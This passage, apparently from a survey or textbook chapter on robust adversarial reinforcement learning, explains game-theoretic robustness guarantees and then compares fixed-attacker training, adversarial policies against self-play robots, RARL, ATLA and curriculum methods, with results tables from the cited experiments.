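Randomisation is unnecessary in some games, such as Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic game, but necessary in their noisy game. In the motor example, only the victim has to randomise. Its coin flip raises its guarantee from 0.64 to 0.81, which closes the gap completely because an attacker that always plays 0 holds every victim to at most 0.81.

Neural networks restrict policies in less obvious ways. Suppose the victim's network cannot represent any probability between 30% and 70% for either route. The best worst-case result it can achieve falls to 0.41, although the guard still cannot hold such victims below 0.91. Real networks also share parameters between states, so changing the action probabilities in one state changes them in others, but Shapley's proof assumes they can be chosen separately in every state.

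Averaging two policies does not average their returns, which is another difficulty the proof avoids by working step by step. Against a guard that always watches left, always going left earns 0 and always going right earns 10, but mixing them equally at each step earns 0.91 instead of 5. A victim could get the 5 by flipping a coin once at the start and sticking to that route, but a guard that watches left once and right from then on would hold it to 0.5. Within a single step, returns do average, so the minimax theorem applies, but training that adjusts a whole network at once cannot rely on this.

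It can therefore stop at a pair of policies that resists small changes but not large ones. One of Guo and colleagues' test games is a good illustration. One agent picks $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$$

and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues list $x=6$, $y=0$ as the equilibrium, where $f$ is −108. Small changes to $x$ do make the first agent worse off. But $x=-50$ would give it −147,500, so with the range they state, the point is only a local equilibrium. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, warn that the solutions found by existing robust training methods are local in this sense and may be far from the intended one.

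Continuous actions can break the minimax equality even when both agents can randomise. In one well-known counterexample, each agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff jumps when the numbers are equal or exactly a half apart. The maximising agent can guarantee only 1/3, while its opponent cannot guarantee holding it below 3/7. The gap depends on these jumps, since the equality holds for any one-step game on the same range with a continuous payoff. The problem is less likely for a robot with bounded motor forces and smoothly varying rewards, but a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls can introduce a jump.

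A developer who can't rely on the equality can still look for the policy that does best when the attacker responds to it:

$$\pi_\nu^{S}\in\arg\max_{\pi_\nu}\ \min_{\pi_\alpha}\ V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}$$

Game theorists call this the Stackelberg solution, with the victim as leader and the attacker as follower. In a finite discounted game where both players can randomise freely, the victim's Stackelberg policy is also its policy in a Nash equilibrium. When policies are restricted, a Stackelberg solution can exist even if no Nash equilibrium does.

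| Policies allowed in the guard game | Victim commits first (Stackelberg) | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Any probabilities | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Victim cannot mix between 30% and 70% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Deterministic only | 0 | 10 |

The Stackelberg order is also closer to practice. In Guo and colleagues' threat model, the attacker trains against a fixed victim, and the developer updates the victim only after it has lost many games. The figures in the last column are too optimistic for such a developer, because a deterministic victim that earns 10 against a committed guard earns nothing against one that adapts.

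### Hidden states and undiscounted games

Shapley's theorem assumes that both agents see the true state, so it doesn't cover observation attacks such as those in Han and colleagues' two-state game. Memory can also be useful when an agent doesn't know what its opponent wants, because it can learn from the opponent's past moves. Kazari and Dán note that the agent's policy then need not be stationary, even if it sees the state perfectly.

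The definition also depends on discounting. Designers of systems that run indefinitely sometimes maximise the average reward per step instead. Under that criterion, the Big Match, a classic game, has no equilibrium in stationary policies, and the agents need memory to secure its value. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, recover stationary equilibria for games with uncertain transitions by assuming irreducibility, which roughly means that the agents can never be permanently cut off from part of the game. The guard game violates this assumption because capture is permanent. A guard that mixes equally eventually catches every victim, so every victim's worst-case average reward is 0 and the criterion doesn't distinguish robust victims from fragile ones.

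### Attackers the model leaves out

The guarantee holds against every attacker in the game, but not against attackers outside it. In the earlier guard game with partial control, a victim that always goes right is guaranteed 4.74 against an attacker with a budget of 0.1, but not against a stronger one. A victim can still be robust where the guarantee no longer applies. When Liu and colleagues trained simulated sumo-wrestling robots with one attack budget and tested them with another, the robots were still much more robust.

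The guarantee still holds against attackers with goals of their own, because it covers every policy an attacker could follow, but the victim may be needlessly cautious. If a guard watches left for reasons unrelated to the victim, a victim that always goes right earns 10, while the equilibrium victim earns 0.91.

Kazari and Dán make this objection to max-min training in general. They consider a team of cooperating agents, one of which may have broken down or come under an attacker's control. Let $V_{\max}$ be the team's best return without an attacker, and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that an attacker controlling that agent can inflict on the team's normal policy. They define an attack's severity as the share of this range that the normal policy loses, and divide the attacks into $K$ equal bands of severity. A team that maximises its worst case within band $k$, counting from the mildest, then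 satisfies

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

against any attack in that band. Regret is the difference between the best possible return against that attack and the return the team actually gets. The reason for the bound is simple. The normal policy already loses no more than this amount to any attack in the band, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\max}$. With ten bands, regret in the mildest is at most a tenth of the range. With one band, which is ordinary max-min training, the bound is the whole range.

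The team doesn't know which band it is in. Kazari and Dán therefore look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where each agent acts optimally given its beliefs about the others and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their objective is the average regret, weighted by the designer's prior probabilities for the types of attacker. This weakens the protection, because a severe attacker that the designer thought improbable has little weight in the average.

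Designers could also give the attacker its own reward function to represent its goals, but a Nash equilibrium defines robustness only when the game is zero-sum. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with proving that stationary equilibria still exist in general-sum games with any number of agents. The saddle-point inequality no longer follows, however, because its derivation used $R_\alpha=-R_\nu$. Suppose that the guard earns 1 for every step it spends on the left and nothing for catching the victim. A guard that always watches left and a victim that always goes right are then in equilibrium, and the victim earns 10, even though it is as exploitable as a victim can be. The Stackelberg solution has the same flaw if the victim relies on the guard's stated goals, because going right is also the victim's best commitment.

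### Corrupted teammates

Many systems have several agents to protect, and an attacker may take over any of them. An ordinary Nash equilibrium between the agents does not by itself protect them, because it only ensures that no agent can gain by changing its own policy. Suppose three robots can each lift a load or wait. A robot that waits always earns 0.5, while a robot that lifts earns 1 if all three lift and 0 otherwise. Lifting together is a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that switched to waiting would earn 0.5 instead of 1. But if an attacker takes over one robot and makes it wait, the other two earn 0. Waiting together is also a Nash equilibrium, and there an honest robot earns 0.5 whatever the others do.

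*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2024) proposes the Adversarially Robust Nash Equilibrium for such cases. It applies to a game with $n$ agents in which an attacker can corrupt any subset of up to $k$ of them at deployment, and the agents choose their policies knowing this. Nika and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, so the honest agents don't have to share a single reward. The honest agents don't know which of their partners are corrupted, if any, whereas the Stackelberg solution above assumes that the developer knows which agent is the attacker. The number $k$ is the attack budget, so a designer who sets it to 1 has no guarantee against two corrupted agents.

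## Training a victim against a fixed attacker

In fixed-attacker training, the developer freezes one attacker's policy and trains the victim against it, so the attacker never adapts to what the victim learns. This avoids the main difficulty of finding an equilibrium victim, which is that the strongest attacker changes with the victim.

### A stationary problem

When the attacker is fixed, the victim faces an ordinary MDP, which Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) call "a standard RL task" in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. The task is stationary, meaning that an action taken in a given state has the same outcome probabilities throughout training. Old experience therefore stays valid, and the victim can average over all of it.

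Q-learning, a standard method, shows why this helps. The victim keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of its return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a finite MDP, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that the victim keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof needs fixed transition probabilities and rewards, and a frozen attacker supplies both. In the guard game, with a guard that always watches left, the estimate for going left settles at 0 and the estimate for going right climbs to 10.

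The proof covers tables of estimates but not neural networks. Most of the robots described below learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs a batch of games with the current policy and then shifts the policy a limited distance towards the actions that did better than expected. PPO can still get stuck at a poor policy, but with the attacker frozen, a drop in the victim's return can't come from the attacker improving.

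If the deployed attacker is the one used in training, the result is also correct. In the guard game, the victim then earns eleven times as much as the equilibrium victim. Small differences between the two attackers do limited damage. A step in one of Bui and colleagues' proofs gives a bound for games where the reward depends only on the state:

$$\big|V^{\pi_\nu,\pi'_\alpha}-V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma H}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\sum_{a}\big|\pi'_\alpha(a\mid s)-\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)\big|$$

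Here $\pi_\alpha$ is the training attacker, $\pi'_\alpha$ is the deployed one, and $H$ is the largest value any state has for the victim against the training attacker. Rewards in the guard game also depend on the actions, but the victim still earns less as the guard strays more often from its training behavior. If the guard strays to the right route on 1% of steps, the victim earns 9.1 instead of 10, and at 5% it earns 6.6.

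### Overfitting to one attacker

A guard that always watches right differs as much as possible from the training attacker and reduces the same victim's return to 0. Bui and colleagues give the equivalent example in rock-paper-scissors, where a player trained against an opponent who always plays rock learns to play paper every time, and then loses every game to an opponent who plays scissors.

The developer could respond by retraining the victim against the new guard, but this only moves the weakness:

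| Victim | Return if the guard always watches left | Return if the guard always watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against "always left" | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained against "always right" | 0 | 10 |
| Equilibrium victim | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mixing the two guards doesn't help either. Suppose a coin flip decides which guard each training episode uses. A victim that always goes right earns 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 5. The equilibrium victim averages 0.91, so training favours the fragile victim, whose high reward against one guard makes up for earning nothing against the other.

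Training against a stronger fixed attacker does not guarantee a robust victim. Every victim earns 0.91 against the equilibrium guard, so training does not favour the robust one and may produce a victim that always goes right. More generally, the victim always has a deterministic best response to a fixed attacker, so it never needs to randomise to do well in training, even in games where it must randomise to be robust.

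### Random and scripted attackers

Untrained attackers such as random sensor noise, pushes of random strength and scripted opponents also count as fixed, because none of them changes as the victim learns. Another common choice is domain randomization, where the simulator draws physical properties such as mass and friction at random for each episode and keeps them constant until the episode ends. A victim that can't observe these properties directly may benefit from memory, which lets it work out from its first few steps how slippery the floor is.

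Such attackers need little compute, and they are the right choice for disturbances that are random. But they rarely find a victim's worst case, so a victim can beat a range of them, including strong ones, and still have a serious weakness. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, prepared an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that won more than 94% of its games against each of the seven scripted opponents supplied with the game. They then trained an attacker that won 98% of its games against this agent.

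### Attacking victims trained by self-play

The best-known demonstration of this problem dates from 2019, when Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, where each agent practises against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. These victims had met many opponents in training. The attackers trained for less than 3% as long as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Their only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

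The attack was tested in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, described earlier, a blocker that never stood up stopped the runner in 86% of episodes. The attacker also never stood up in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked poorly in the fourth game, Sumo Ants, which uses four-legged robots.

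Gleave and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar behavior alone could defeat the victims, by having them play a robot that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so it was not enough there, but they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

To investigate how the attacker was winning, Gleave and colleagues also "masked" the runner, replacing its view of the blocker's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. The runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing, but the blocker could still get in its way.

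| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Trained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but it made the trained attacker almost harmless. The attacker was therefore winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. The runner's neural network activity also differed more from its activity in normal play when it faced the attacker than when it faced the random opponent.

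These results also mean that the players can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, since the attacker is better than the ordinary blocker against one runner and far worse against another. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution about self-play, which works best when an agent that beats its predecessors is also better in general.

They suggested that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the victim's observations. An attacker's joint positions account for 24 numbers in a humanoid victim's observations and 15 in a four-legged victim's. However, the two kinds of robot also differ in how easily they fall. Czempin and Gleave later provided cleaner evidence from Simple Push, a game in which two agents move around a plane. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded after they added a channel through which the agents could send each other any of 50 symbols,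 even though the symbols didn't affect the game's physics.

The 86% win rate belongs to the best of five attackers. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack from eight random starting points and found an average win rate of just over 50%, little better than the ordinary blocker's. A typical training run therefore produces a much weaker attacker than the best of five. But the 86% is more relevant to a developer, because a real attacker can also train several policies and keep the best.

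### Fine-tuning against the attacker

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by fine-tuning it, meaning that they continued its training, now against the frozen attacker. They trained one version against only the attacker and another against either the attacker or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode.

Both versions learned to beat the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (Gleave and colleagues give the original win rate as 86% in some places and 87% in others.) The runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Mixed training largely prevented this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

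Gleave and colleagues then froze the two repaired runners and trained a new attacker against each. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had before the repair, so the runners were no more robust against their worst known opponents than before. The new attackers also beat the original runner.

The original attacker made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning had protected the runner against attacks that rely on confusion, and that a larger version of the defence might work. That is plausible, but the win rates don't support it yet, since an attacker that could no longer confuse the runner had found a method at least as effective. Czempin and Gleave suggest, less hopefully, that training against one attacker may just move the victim to another local equilibrium,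 where it resists that attacker but not attackers it hasn't trained against.

### Retraining on stronger attackers

Later researchers built stronger attackers and retrained victims against them. Wu and colleagues gave their attacker a bonus for changing the victim's actions, weighted by how closely the victim was attending to the attacker. The attacker won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass. After retraining, the victim, which plays the runner, beat this attacker more than 95% of the time but won only 16.3% of games against an ordinary blocker. In Gleave and colleagues' tests, the original runner had won about half its games against an ordinary blocker. In the table-tennis game Pong, a retrained victim also beat its attacker more than 95% of the time, and won 41.4% of games against an ordinary opponent.

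Wu and colleagues suspected that the runner had forgotten ordinary play because its retraining contained no ordinary games. Guo and colleagues' 2021 experiments support this explanation. When they mixed ordinary games into the retraining, the runner's win rate against an ordinary opponent fell only from 60% to 59%. The StarCraft II agent's win rate rose from 46% to 83%, though some of that gain may come from the extra practice.

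Their attacker was stronger partly because it had a different goal. Many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum. StarCraft II, for instance, rewards each player for collecting resources, so an attacker that maximises its own reward can do well without harming the victim. Guo and colleagues instead trained the attacker to maximise the difference between its return and the victim's, which raised its win rate in StarCraft II from 31% to the 98% mentioned above. Training it only to minimise the victim's return failed completely in that game, although all three goals would be equivalent in a zero-sum game.

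They then retrained one victim against their own attacker and another against an attacker trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. They tested each victim against both attackers. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or drew.

| Game | Retrained on Guo's attacker: against Guo's | against Gleave's | Retrained on Gleave's attacker: against Guo's | against Gleave's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
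| Kick and Defend | 68 | 66 | 35 | 73 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 93 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Sumo Humans | 90 | 82 | 71 | 80 |
| Sumo Ants | 98 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| StarCraft II | 89 | 99 | 4 | 87 |

Overfitting was most extreme in StarCraft II. A victim retrained against the weaker attacker avoided defeat in 87% of games against it, but in only 4% against the stronger one. Retraining against the stronger attacker protected the victim from both. The results from Sumo Ants are less informative because attackers in that game mostly played for draws, so the victim rarely lost even before retraining.

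Guo and colleagues concluded that developers should retrain against the most powerful attacker they can find. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that the resulting victim is robust because, as Czempin and Gleave point out, nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained victims. Gleave and colleagues had trained a new attacker against their own retrained runners, and the apparent improvement disappeared.

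Bui and colleagues' results illustrate how quickly the most powerful known attacker can change. Their attacker learns to imitate the victim and uses the imitation to predict the victim's next move. They tested it in Kick and Defend against victims that had trained on a mixture of ordinary games and games against one attacker:

| Attacker used in retraining | Victim's wins against Bui's attacker |
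|---|---|
| None (original victim) | 10% |
| Gleave's | 31% |
| Guo's | 52% |
| Bui's | 91% |

Retraining on older attackers helped, so some of what the victims learned transferred, but it protected them much less than training on the attacker they would face. Even the 91% is not a worst-case result, because Bui and colleagues had trained this attacker against the original victim rather than the retrained one. Mixing in ordinary games also did not always preserve normal play. In Sumo Ants, the original victim won 44% of games against an ordinary opponent, while the victims retrained on the three kinds of attacker won between 24% and 33%.

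### When a fixed attacker is enough

Fixed-attacker training suits disturbances that do not react to the victim, if the developer can measure them accurately. For example, wind does not adapt to a drone's control policy, and a scripted opponent in a factory test follows the same script every time.

The choice is harder when the developer isn't sure whether the attacker will adapt. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the guard always watches left, and that otherwise it finds the best response to the victim. A victim that always goes right earns $10p$ on average, while the equilibrium victim earns 0.91 in either case, so going right is better whenever $p$ exceeds one in eleven. A developer who cares only about average return should therefore accept a large risk of meeting an adaptive guard, but one who must avoid having the victim caught at the first step should not. $p$ may also fall after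 release, since a victim that always goes right gives attackers a reason to adapt.

An attacker also needs some way to adapt. The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' experiments could play unlimited games against a frozen victim. If a developer can prevent such practice, for example by limiting how many games each user may play, an attacker is less likely to discover the victim's weaknesses, and a fixed attacker becomes a better approximation of a real one.

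Retraining against a frozen attacker is also a reasonable emergency repair. A company that finds players using a particular attack can retrain its agent on those games, mixed with ordinary ones so that it doesn't forget how to play, and release a version that resists the attack. In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues warn that a new attacker can easily get around such a repair. The company can then retrain again, but if it keeps doing so, it is no longer training against a fixed attacker.

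## Training both agents by turns

A developer can turn the cycle of attacking and retraining the victim into a training method. The developer updates the victim against a frozen attacker, then updates the attacker against the frozen victim, and repeats. Pinto and colleagues called this robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), and most later work on joint training for robots starts from their version.

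### The loop

Both agents start with random neural networks. Each round of RARL then has four steps:

1. Play a batch of episodes with the current attacker and victim.
2. Update the victim to increase its return. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times without changing the attacker.
3. Freeze the victim and play a new batch.
4. Update the attacker to lower the victim's return. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then start the next round.

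Every batch records the states, both agents' actions and the victim's rewards. Each agent's update uses the states, that agent's own actions and the rewards, with the sign of the rewards flipped for the attacker. Neither update needs the opponent's actions, since a frozen opponent is part of the environment. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, for both updates. Like PPO, TRPO learns only from episodes played with the current policies, so every update needs a new batch.

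Shapley's operator would instead require solving a matrix game in every state. Pinto and colleagues rejected that approach because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL solves only one-agent problems, but taking turns is not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium. With very long turns in the guard game, for example, each agent would reach its best response before the swap, and the two would keep switching routes in response to each other.

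The agents can also update simultaneously. One batch of episodes then serves both updates, but each agent responds to the opponent as it was before the update. In the guard game, let $p$ be the victim's probability of going right and $q$ the guard's probability of watching left. The victim gets through a step with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression is $2q-1$ in $p$ and $2p-1$ in $q$. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.6 and each update moves a probability by half its slope, upwards for the victim and downwards for the guard. The victim's first update raises $p$ to 0.7. If the agents take turns, the guard then responds to 0.7 and lowers $q$ to 0.4. If they update simultaneously, the guard responds to the old 0.6 and lowers $q$ only to 0.5.

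### Origins in control theory

Control engineers had used the same idea for decades. In H-infinity control, the designer treats nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game and looks for a controller that copes with the worst disturbance. Pinto and colleagues credit Morimoto and Doya with bringing this formulation into reinforcement learning in 2005. Morimoto and Doya's "actor-disturber-critic" method used one component to control the system, one to disturb it and one to estimate the return, and did not need a model of the system's physics. RARL extends this method to deep neural networks.

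Another motive for Pinto and colleagues was that a victim can do well on average over many possible simulators and still fail in some of them. They therefore wanted to maximise its average return over the worst few per cent of cases, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. An earlier method, EPOpt, found such cases by varying properties such as friction and mass. In RARL, the attacker searches for them, and a larger force limit corresponds to a smaller and worse share of cases. This correspondence is informal, since Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting a force into a percentage.

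### The RARL experiments

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained 50 victims with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, from different random starting points. The table gives the score of each group's best victim when nothing disturbed it.

| Robot | No attacker in training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
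| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL improved the best score from 50 runs by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and made almost no difference on the other three robots. The average over all 50 runs is a better measure of a typical run, and by that measure RARL scored higher on every robot except the pole on a cart, an easy task where the methods tied. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from run to run.

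Pinto and colleagues then tested robustness by freezing each victim and training a new attacker against it. They found that the RARL victims performed better than those trained without an attacker. They also changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground. When the friction changed, victims trained without an attacker scored much worse, while the RARL victims lost less. When both properties changed together, RARL did better for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Mass and friction had stayed constant during training, so these results support the idea that learning to resist pushes also prepares a robot for errors in the simulator.

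The attackers learned sensible tactics. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the attacker pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the victim could have slowed down.

These experiments compare joint training with training without an attacker. Pinto and colleagues argued that a victim could overfit to a fixed attacker, but they did not train a victim against one. Some or all of the gain might therefore have come from practising under strong disturbances, which random pushes or a fixed attacker could also have provided.

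### Taking turns with an observation attacker

Zhang and colleagues applied the loop to observation attacks in 2021 and called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The attacker's network outputs a change to each coordinate of the victim's observation, and the program clips any change that exceeds the permitted limit. The victim learns from the altered observations because training it on the true ones gave worse results. Both agents used PPO, and training switched between them after every update.

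Because a victim facing an observation attacker needs memory, Zhang and colleagues also trained victims with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. Some of these victims also had a smoothing penalty for acting very differently in neighbouring states. For each kind of training, they trained 21 victims and reported the one with median robustness. They then attacked it in six ways, including with 100 to 200 newly trained attackers. The table gives the victim's score under the most damaging attack.

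| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Simple gradient-based attacker | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Smoothing only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

On all four robots, victims trained with ATLA scored higher under attack than victims trained without an attacker, and adding memory raised their scores further. Victims with memory but no attacker in training still scored only −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Smoothing alone, which needs no trained attacker, beat plain ATLA on every robot. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures show the opposite. Combining ATLA, memory and smoothing gave the best results under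 attack on every robot, but somewhat reduced performance in undisturbed play. On HalfCheetah, for example, the score fell from 7,117 to 6,157.

The second row comes closest to testing joint training against a simpler attacker. That attacker follows a set rule instead of learning, using the victim's own estimates of its return to choose a damaging false state. ATLA did better on all four robots. But the rule also produces a weak attack, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an attacker that learns from the benefit of a stronger one. The attacker isn't strictly fixed either, because its attacks change as the victim's estimates change.

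Zhang and colleagues report that training with an attacker took more steps but reliably converged. But robustness did not rise steadily. Under one strong attack, the Walker2d victim with memory and smoothing scored 1,744 after 40% of its training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The Hopper victim's score fell from 3,181 after 80% of its training to 2,244 at the end. Stopping at the wrong time can therefore leave a developer with a much weaker victim.

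### Starting with an imperfect attacker

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) tried to make early training easier. A victim that has just started learning may earn nothing against a capable attacker, which leaves it without useful feedback. The problem is worst when rewards are rare, and plain RARL did notably badly on one such task, in which the victim has to swing a pole upright.

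Their attacker begins by making mistakes. In each state, it chooses an action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-Q(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is roughly the victim's expected return if the attacker takes that action, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. Suppose that one push would leave the victim with a return of 10 and another with 8. At a temperature of 10, the attacker picks the more damaging push 55% of the time. At 1 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. Economists call this bounded rationality. When both agents choose their actions this way, each responding to the other, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, which becomes a Nash equilibrium as the temperatures approach zero.

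A higher temperature also makes the attacker's response less abrupt. In the guard game, the guard's best response jumps from one route to the other as soon as the victim's probability of going right passes 50%. A guard with a positive temperature shifts gradually, so a small change in that probability no longer makes the guard switch routes completely.

The temperature then has to fall, and Reddi and colleagues let the victim's progress set the pace. The program draws temperatures from a distribution $p$ and after each round moves it towards a target concentrated near zero:

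$$\min_{p}\ D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[V(\tau)\big]\ge\xi,\qquad D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\epsilon$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $V(\tau)$ is the victim's return against an attacker with temperature $\tau$. The first condition keeps the victim's expected return above a threshold $\xi$. The second prevents sudden jumps. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the attacker is still making mistakes when training ends. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the attacker changes faster than the victim can adapt.

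In theory, the attacker starts out completely random, but the published settings give an average starting temperature of only 0.05. At that temperature, a push that lowers the victim's return by 0.1 more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. The victims' returns in several of these tasks reach the hundreds, so an attacker with accurate estimates would be far from random even at the start.

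Reddi and colleagues compared five ways of training with an attacker on 15 simulated control tasks, and deliberately let the attackers apply strong forces. The table shows the average change relative to SAC (soft actor-critic), a single-agent method trained without an attacker. "Performance" appears to mean the return against a new attacker trained on the frozen victim, though the paper also uses the phrase "nominal performance". "Robustness" is the return without an attacker when properties such as mass and friction change.

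| Training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random noise added to the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a preset schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised as the victim improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Temperature lowered as the victim improves | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The fourth method is the most useful comparison because it used the same kind of automatic schedule to raise the attacker's maximum force. It did worse than plain RARL on both measures, so starting with a weak attacker is not enough by itself. One possible reason is that a high-temperature attacker can still push hard, but in poorly chosen directions, so the victim faces large disturbances from the start.

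The force schedule did better in a separate maze test, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal through a crosswind that the attacker controlled. The robot trained with the temperature schedule learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving the others, and could withstand winds four times as strong as in training. The force schedule sometimes succeeded at that strength, while plain RARL settled on a poor policy.

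### Steadier estimates of the return

SAC learns partly through critics, which are networks that estimate the return from taking an action in a given state. When the attacker changes, so does the true return, and the critics have to catch up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, identify this as a main source of instability in joint training. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who attacked the runner in 2021.)

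SAC's use of old data probably makes the problem worse. Unlike TRPO, it stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. In the 2025 experiments, the buffer could hold a million steps, but each victim collected at most about 500,000 during training. No steps were discarded, so even at the end of training, victims were still learning partly from games against the earliest attackers.

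SAC normally has two critics and uses the lower estimate, to avoid overconfidence. Wu and colleagues instead gave each agent five critics and combined their estimates as

$$Q = \text{mean} + \beta\times\text{standard deviation}$$

with $\beta$ falling from 1 to about 0.19 during training. If the critics estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the combined value is 11.6 at the start and 10.3 at the end, whereas the lowest estimate is 8. The idea is that early optimism encourages the victim to try actions whose value is uncertain, and that averaging reduces the noise. To keep the critics from all making the same errors, Wu and colleagues gave them different starting weights and varied their internal structure.

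The method produced higher returns against newly trained attackers than four other versions of joint training on all four tasks. In the pole task with rare rewards, it averaged 335, compared with 111 for the temperature schedule that Wu and colleagues had built it on. They also measured how much robustness fell between successive checks during training. In the pole task, the average drop was 17% for the method and 36% for the schedule. On Cheetah-Run, where a robot similar to HalfCheetah has to run fast, the method's average drop was 7.7%, larger than for plain RARL (6.9%) or SAC without an attacker (4.5%).

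Removing the optimistic formula hurt performance more than removing either of the method's other two parts, and using more than five critics added little benefit. The theory is less convincing than the experiments. Wu and colleagues claim that the combined estimate approaches the true value as training continues, but their proof treats the average of a few noisy critics as exactly correct. They also claim that the method inherits RARL's guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, but RARL has no such guarantee.

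### Sparing a victim that is about to fall

A strong attacker can knock a walking robot over again and again, so that it spends its training on the floor and rarely practises walking. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group addresses this by changing the attacker's reward to

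$$r_\alpha = -\big(r_\nu + R(s)\big)$$

where $R(s)$ is larger when the victim is in danger. For a walker, the risk rises when its torso drops below a height of 1.2, for example. The attacker therefore loses reward by keeping the victim close to a fall. On Walker-Run, a task in which a two-legged robot has to run, this produced higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while an attacker that pushed harder in dangerous states made training much less stable.

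The two rewards no longer sum to zero, so an equilibrium of this game does not have the usual worst-case guarantee. The attacker's reward now discourages some of the most damaging attacks. The final test is still fair because it uses a new attacker whose explicit objective is to reduce the victim's return.

The second change concerns SAC's two critics. Wu and colleagues found that attacks make them disagree more, and that always using the lower estimate then makes the victim too pessimistic. They added a penalty for disagreement to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

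$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4S}$$

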